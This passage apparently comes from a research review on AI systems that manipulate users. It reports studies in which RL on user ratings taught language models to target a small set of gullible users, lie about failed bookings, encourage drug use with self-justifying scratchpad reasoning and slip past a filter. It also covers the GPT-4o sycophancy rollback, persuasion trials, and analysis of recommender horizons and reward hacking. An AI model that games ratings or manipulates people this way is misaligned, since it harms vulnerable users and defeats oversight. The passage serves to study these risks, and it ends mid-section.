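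The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable warning of manipulation. Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write out their goals in a private scratchpad before answering. Occasionally a model wrote that it was exploiting the user's weaknesses. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the model read in its prompt that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine, and it concluded that the doctors were wrong. Training had distorted the models' reasoning even though it never involved the scratchpad and so never rewarded any particular reasoning. However, the test instructions were extreme and repeatedly pressed the model to justify its motives, which may have encouraged elaborate excuses.

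### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues next checked whether existing tests would have caught the problem. Two of the three tests, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, measure sycophancy. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether a model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics changes when the user claims to have written it or to like it. The third measures how often a model produces toxic text. The table gives Williams and colleagues' results, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour.

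| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

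The tests gave some warning about the models trained on political questions or on therapy users who were all gameable, but none about the model that targeted 2% of its users or the one that lied about bookings. The model trained with safety data scored much better than the original, although it still encouraged users' harmful habits. A developer relying on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

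This is partly because the test questions have little in common with a therapy session and contain no sign that the user is gullible. But the harmful behaviour carried over to new variants of the training setting and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

The same limitation applies to sycophancy scores in a system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) if they come from general tests of this kind. A low score is good evidence that the model doesn't flatter the average user, but little evidence of how it treats an unusual user whose history it knows.

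The tests could be improved by including the cues that mark a gameable user. When a reader of the blog post asked about this, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse, and said that developers could afford to run such tests periodically on every user's stored memory. He expected them to catch only some of the harmful behaviour, because the judge model had already missed the subtler kinds. Outside evaluators are at a further disadvantage because they would need access to the training conversations to write tests that resemble them.

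### How much depends on the simulation?

Language models played the users, supplied the ratings and made most of the judgments about harm. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some users reward bad advice, so its high ratings are not surprising. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that turn out well.

Their main reply is that the argument requires only that a few real users behave like the simulated ones. People may like having their views confirmed, or rate a reply before its bad effects appear. They may be unable to see what the assistant did, and some may reward harmful replies on purpose. A trial with real users would require repeatedly deploying a model that might be learning to encourage drug use, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

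This reply is persuasive about what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The prompts guaranteed only that manipulation would be rewarded, so it is more informative that a simple training method found it despite earlier safety training, confined it to 2% of users and worked around a filter.

Evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human feedback could make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative indication because those models knew nothing about the individual evaluators. But misleading someone about code is very different from encouraging a relapse.

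*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. People also trusted sycophantic models more, which supports the assumption that real users approve of models that validate them. According to the paper, positive feedback from these users can make models more sycophantic, but the study does not show that any of the 11 models became sycophantic this way.

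Model size is a weaker objection. The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour emerged in these too. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might resist such training better because its safety training is more robust, or it might be better at identifying gameable users. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments cannot show whether a frontier model's resistance would outweigh its skill at finding such users.

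### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released a model trained partly on real users' ratings and had to withdraw it within days. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

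OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

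The checks before release also failed. The new model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had responded well. Both the trial and part of the training measured approval, including thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would be expected to do well in the trial. OpenAI later called the decision wrong, said it would add sycophancy tests, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good.

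This episode is the best public evidence that approval-based training can go wrong in a major product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulated experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with and without the thumbs-up signal. Unlike the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, the behaviour was so widespread that OpenAI recognised it over a weekend. A version that flattered only a small group of dependent users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

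Sycophancy can also have other causes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer gave more wrong answers, especially when users stated a belief. A company could therefore make a model more sycophantic just by giving it a friendlier tone. Williams and colleagues noted that it was unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text a model learns from beforehand. Separating the two requires comparing the same model at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this for the open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, starting from pretraining. Until such comparisons exist for commercial models, a high sycophancy score alone is not evidence that a model learned to exploit its raters.

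### Winning approval and changing what people want

A model can raise its ratings by getting approval for its current reply, or by changing the person so that they approve of later replies more easily. Nearly all the evidence from language models concerns the first. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation ended after one reply, so the model couldn't benefit from changing what the user would want later. It identified users who already rewarded validation and validated them. In the booking setting, the model gained approval because users believed something false. This fits the final-reward reading of RLHF, in which people judge a reply after it has affected them.

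Action advice comes closest to the second. There the model encouraged a risky step in its first reply, which changed the user's situation and improved their mood. The better mood then raised the rating of the model's next reply, much as soothing Alice raised a later rating for her assistant. But this happened over two exchanges, and the researchers had built the link between the risky step and the better mood into the simulation.

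For this reason, Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which Everitt and colleagues had used. They thought "tampering" better suited to deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They grant that the mathematics of changing reward functions could also describe their results. The distinction still matters because a model that exploits a weakness people already have may need a different remedy from one that creates a new weakness.

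Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, to look for longer-term strategies, did not noticeably increase harm compared with one or two exchanges. Training was unstable at that length, so the result probably reflects the method more than the incentive. Still, the experiment does not prove that language models learn to reshape their users over time.

Sycophancy might still change people even if training doesn't reward the change. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, describes reports of conversations in which users grew more detached from reality while the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Some of them had expressed fear or doubt about what was happening to them. Training that rewards only the next reply could produce such an assistant. The lasting change in the user would then be a side effect, as it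 may be for recommenders that optimise for immediate clicks.

OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode did not clearly separate the two problems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret, but it would also favour an assistant like the one that soothed Alice, who ended up content and endorsed the result.

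## How much do AI systems change what people believe and want?

Training can reward a system for changing people only if people change in response to what it shows or tells them. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much chat assistants can influence people, using experiments and records of ordinary use. Most of the experiments record an opinion or a single choice within minutes of exposure, so they provide more evidence about beliefs than about lasting preferences.

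### How far one conversation can move an opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

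The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation. The table gives the human persuaders' results on the same scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
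| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost to the AI again even after coaching in which they practised against it and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Among participants who had initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

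The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

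Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up. Training on human judgement will do little to push a model towards accuracy if raters side with whoever supplies the most claims and can't tell which are false.

Fact-filled messages probably persuade people largely by changing what they believe, which counts as influence in a DR-MDP. But someone who starts to support a policy after hearing that it saves money may still want the same things as before.

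The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These results come from people who had signed up for paid conversations with strangers, and few people would otherwise give a persuader 14 minutes. Chatbots may also lose some influence as they become politically controversial. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find chatbots less persuasive when they consider them biased.

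### Influence that people don't notice

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues, including standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Some used an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey after the task, people who had used the assistant held views closer to the side it favoured.

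The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others afterwards, because both measures can protect people against misinformation, but neither reduced the shift. One possible explanation is that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, as Kanwal and Tran mention. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase has in a sense chosen it, and may then treat the opinion as their own.

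The researchers in that study deliberately biased the assistant. In a *PNAS Nexus* paper, also from March 2026, Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues tested the effect of AI summaries that nobody had deliberately biased. They had 1,912 people read about two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968, in either Wikipedia entries or summaries by GPT-4o. The model's default summaries were factually accurate, but people who read them expressed more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a news release about the study, the effects were modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for factual information.

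The comparison with Wikipedia has the same problem as the inaction baseline in a DR-MDP. Wikipedia's editors also have to choose what to emphasise, so the experiment compares the opinions of GPT-4o's readers with those of Wikipedia's readers, not with those of people who read a neutral account. It still shows that a model can change opinions when neither its developer nor its user asked it to.

Summaries can also affect purchases. In an experiment at UC San Diego, people who read language-model summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The choices had low stakes, and participants could say they would buy a product without spending any money.

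*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about money or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help, while a manipulative one had the hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option.

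In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the manipulative agent and in 28.3% after talking to the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives the neutral agent's rate as 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A second manipulative agent, which could draw on psychological tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency, had about the same effect as the first, which had only a hidden goal.

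Most participants did not seem to mind the manipulation. About 86% of those who talked to the first manipulative agent found it helpful. The figure for the neutral agent was only slightly higher in the emotional scenarios, but it was 97.5% in the financial ones. Helpfulness ratings would therefore have been a weak warning of manipulation. Without being asked, 13% of participants in the financial scenarios and 8% in the emotional ones mentioned signs of hidden motives.

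The scenarios were invented and people had little other information about the options, so following the agent's advice had no real consequences for them and was often reasonable, which probably inflates the rates. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues had screened out people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress. This may have removed some of the people who are easiest to manipulate, the group that the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to target.

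### How long the changes last

Few experiments follow up with participants. Earlier follow-ups of persuasive conversations with AI had stopped at one or two months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

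The effect on donations had also disappeared. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not donate a detectably larger share of it than the control group.

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained after ten months. The follow-up was not preregistered, and the 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But a shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect came from a single 14-minute chat about a policy that most people rarely think about, so it is perhaps more surprising that any of it lasted than that most of it faded.

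For an assistant that someone uses every day, the important unknown is whether the effects of many conversations add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each weekly conversation moves a person 13 points and that 5% of the accumulated shift fades each week. The total would grow until the weekly loss equalled the weekly gain, at 260 points on a 100-point scale. People can't move that far, so later conversations must do less than the first, or the shifts must fade faster, or both. An experiment with one conversation can't determine which. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future work.

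Experiments on social media feeds have run for up to six months, but feeds and conversations influence people in different ways. A comparable study of assistants would randomly assign people to use different versions of an assistant for months and ask them what they want from their lives as well as what they think of a policy. It would also need a group without an assistant, to separate the assistant's influence from changes in preferences that would have happened anyway.

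### Manipulation as a capability to test

Some developers treat the ability to manipulate people as a dangerous capability and test for it, as they do for skill in cyberattacks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities the company watches for and how it responds when a model reaches them. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and that would be likely to cause severe harm as a result.

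By contrast, OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework that April. The framework, which has a similar purpose, had originally tracked persuasion alongside cyber and biological risks. The revised version left it to OpenAI's usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that its signatories must assess.

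Capability tests like those of Hackenburg and Sabour give a model a persuasive goal and measure how well it succeeds. They are suited to assessing the risk that a campaign or a fraudster will use the model to persuade people. They are much less suited to assessing an assistant that has learned from its ratings to soothe or flatter, because nobody has instructed it to manipulate and it may do so only with certain users. The results also depend heavily on when the testers measure the effect. The same conversations appear to have a strong effect after 14 minutes and a weak one after ten months, so a threshold for "substantial" change has to specify which measurement counts.

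### Distorted conversations in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what assistants do without such instructions by analysing about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

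A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user leaves many decisions and actions in different areas of life to the AI.

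One Claude model discarded conversations irrelevant to these questions, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The method protects users' privacy by showing the researchers summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

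Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic's summary. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this potential. The other two forms each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

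The AI seldom invented the false beliefs; more often, a user proposed one, the AI enthusiastically agreed, and the user built on that agreement. In some conversations, the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance. In cases involving value judgements, users typically asked whether they or their partner were in the wrong, and the AI gave a judgement. In cases involving actions, the AI often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seem to have sent unchanged.

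The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people because of theories the AI had endorsed, and most of these users still believed the theories. Others wrote that a message the AI had drafted "wasn't me".

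They detected no case of a distorted value judgement in this sample. This category is the closest to a change in preferences, but it was also the hardest for the method to detect. The method relied largely on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not regret anything.

A second dataset contains over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that a user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, probably because those signs included regret.

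This evidence from real users supports the assumption, made in the simulations of feedback gaming, that some people reward replies that may harm them. It is imperfect because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. These conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, but the researchers can't say whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

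High user ratings for disempowering replies would do damage mainly if training also favoured those replies. The team tested this with a preference model, a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose among them. Letting it choose from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

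### When models and people learn from each other

All these studies treat the model as fixed while people change. In practice, developers train new models on what people write and prefer, and people then learn from the new models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to correct. In this account, lock-in can happen even if no objective rewards it, whereas in reward lock-in a system holds one person to old preferences in order to score well.

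In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each person makes a noisy observation of it and consults the AI, which combines everybody's current estimates. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means the other's estimate counts as much as one's own.

In the model, people mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice, the AI learns their inflated confidence, and its next answer is more confident still. Old evidence grows by a factor of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ on each round trip from the AI to the people and back. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it exceeds 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations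 arrive at a steady rate, so the chance errors of the first few rounds dominate and the group becomes certain of a wrong value.

With 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The condition may be harder to meet than this suggests, because Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI averages its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem proves that the final estimate is wrong, but not that it is far off. It also describes facts that people can observe, whereas preferences may have no true value, in which case lock-in would only reduce their variety.

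*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports laboratory evidence that people defer to the AI, which is one part of the loop. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of trials where it agreed.

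Qiu and colleagues looked for the whole feedback loop between people and AI in two ways. First, they used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and gave them opinions on four contentious topics from the internet forum Reddit. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, which had read all their opinions. Over many rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, who differ more from each other than copies of one model do. Real people also had no part in deciding how much the authority was trusted.

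They then studied WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. If the hypothesis is right, the variety of ideas in users' messages should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a version trained on newer human data. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches. When the researchers instead followed the most active users individually, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

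These results are weak evidence for a feedback loop. The study measures the range of topics people raise with a chatbot, which can narrow while their opinions stay just as varied. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at some tasks, regardless of its training data. Qiu and colleagues call the findings early-stage and suggest two stronger tests. Developers could randomise which users get which version, and outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies for only some volunteers.

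## Does a shorter planning horizon remove the incentive to influence people?

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob increases the system's total reward only if that total covers at least three steps. A developer might therefore make the system myopic by training it only on the reward for its next action. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the basic argument for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Changing the people a system serves can improve only its later performance, so a system that ignores later performance gains nothing from changing them.

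Other researchers doubt that a shorter horizon is enough. Tom Everitt and others have described one-step systems that still have an incentive to influence people, and Minmin Chen suggested in a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by showing that a longer horizon affects influence in three ways.

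### What changes as the horizon grows

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to manipulate them, a system trained on five-step episodes cannot finish either within an episode.

A longer horizon also gives the system time to recover the reward it usually loses while changing someone instead of serving their present tastes. The simulated recommender that polarised its users lost clicks on posts they ignored, and needed the rest of the session to make up for those clicks.

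Finally, a longer horizon can take into account harm that takes time to appear. If influence pleases people today but annoys them next week, training that counts next week's reward will discourage it.

A numerical example from Carroll and colleagues shows all three effects. The system either leaves a person alone at every step, which earns 1 each time, or influences them at every step. Influence takes two steps to work, and the person rates each of those steps at −10. The person then has a new reward function and rates the next step at 9, the one after at 8, and so on.

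| Steps counted | Total with influence | Total without influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but doing so reduces its total reward. Influence increases the total at horizons of six to fifteen steps, but at sixteen or more, the falling ratings mean that it reduces the total again. A developer whose system has a ten-step horizon could therefore remove the incentive by shortening the horizon to five steps or extending it to twenty.

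Real systems can influence people in several ways at once, and a horizon that discourages one may encourage another. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that could use clickbait or encourage addiction. Clickbait increases reward immediately but not in the long run, while addiction takes time to increase reward. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could make addictive recommendations worthwhile, and shortening it could bring back the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one.

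### Why lasting gains eventually outweigh any cost

Carroll and colleagues' proof that lasting gains eventually make influence optimal covers one class of DR-MDPs. These are deterministic and have finitely many states and actions. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_N (natural) and θ_I (influenced), and starts in θ_N. The person moves to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a particular reachable state, and never moves back.

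The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, as the number of steps goes to infinity, when the system follows policy π from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial world state and s′ the world state immediately after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max r̄(π_N, s₀, θ_N) > ε,

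where the maximum covers every policy π_N that never influences the person. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. In other words, if an influenced person can yield a higher average reward than an uninfluenced one ever could, the best policy will eventually include influence.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence, carries it out and then follows π. Any reward it loses on the way is a fixed amount, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The constructed policy therefore has the same long-run average reward as π. This means its total reward eventually exceeds that of any given policy without influence by more than ε times the number of steps. Because there are only finitely many policies without influence, some horizon is long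 enough for the constructed policy to beat them all.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. Bob doesn't meet them because he returns to his natural views whenever the system does nothing, although influencing him still earns more reward. The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may not find, since trial and error is unlikely to discover a strategy that loses reward for thousands of steps before it gains any. Still, the result is a fairly general warning about very long horizons, because it doesn't depend on how the system influences the person or why the influenced person gives higher rewards.

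### Clickbait and the case for looking further ahead

A shorter horizon can also lead to more influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can serve ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first, so a recommender with a short horizon favors it, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards.

For example, suppose a trusting user gives a reward of 8 for clickbait and 6 for news. Clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, and they then give only 1 for more clickbait and 2 for news, but one step of news restores their trust. A recommender that maximizes only the immediate reward serves clickbait to trusting users and news to disillusioned ones. Its rewards alternate between 8 and 2, for a total of 50 over ten steps. Serving news at every step would earn 60.

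A recommender that plans two steps ahead can do better. It starts with news, because that can earn 6 + 8, while starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 2. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it always serves news. If it plans once for a session of exactly ten steps, it serves news nine times and then clickbait, because losing trust at the last step can't reduce any later reward. Its total is 62. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version. They add that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test was successful.

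A longer horizon helps here because the harm eventually lowers the reward. A longer horizon would not correct the assistant that soothed Alice, because her ratings stay high. The result also depends on whose standards set the reward. A recommender that scored every step by a trusting user's initial standards would serve clickbait over any horizon, because those standards rank clickbait above news.

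Language models can also influence people within a single step, as they did in the one-reply therapy simulations by Williams and colleagues.

### Systems that are myopic only in name

Developers may also think a system is myopic when it isn't. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video to maximise the user's watch time for the whole session. It chose one video at a time, but the length of a session also depends on the videos it shows afterwards. Each time developers retrain such a system on new data, it learns which videos lead to long sessions when the previous version chooses the rest. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over a long horizon.

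Krueger and colleagues studied how changing the training method can have a similar effect. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. They focused on incentives for auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender can make clicks easier to predict by changing what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. One-step training can hide the incentive to do either, but developers who don't know it is hidden may reveal it by accident.

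Krueger and colleagues built a test for such accidents in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because cooperating always lowers its immediate reward. If it mostly cooperates, training has revealed the incentive to give up reward now for reward later.

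Agents trained with an ordinary myopic method almost never failed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, which counts as failing the test. Agents also failed more often when replacement was more frequent.

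Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the replacement step works over a longer period than each agent's own learning, so it can favour agents that benefit from their earlier cooperation. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward. They think this correlation explains why Q-learning, another myopic method, failed in 10 of 30 runs even though it had no replacement step. But those runs started from specially chosen conditions, and without them the agents always learned to defect.

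Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts what they will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The user becomes more interested in that type. Users like them also become more or less likely to return, depending on how interested they already were. The recommender trains only on predicting the current click. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy improved sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed more at first. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without copying.

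The simulation makes these users like whatever they see, so they change under any recommender, and myopia alone would not stop the change. Krueger and colleagues still often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But the experiment suggests that developers have to check the whole process they use to select a system. A company could reveal the same incentive by testing several one-step recommenders for months and keeping the one with the highest engagement.

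Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When one learner gives up reward to improve an environment, another learner collects the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and replacement at every step. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. The users in each copy had developed differently, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. Groups of real users would probably diverge too.

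### Replacing the system's foresight with an overseer's

Myopia also has a drawback, because many useful actions bring benefits only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) to keep some foresight without rewarding the system for later results. Training counts only one step of reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future.

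In each state sᵢ, MONA favours the action aᵢ that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

On Alice's first day, encouragement earned 6 and soothing 4, so a purely myopic assistant would encourage her. With MONA, the assistant would soothe her only if the overseer gave soothing at least 2 points more approval than encouragement. Her higher ratings later on could affect that choice only through the overseer's approval.

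Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes more than one step to earn high reward in a way its designers would reject. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both methods in each.

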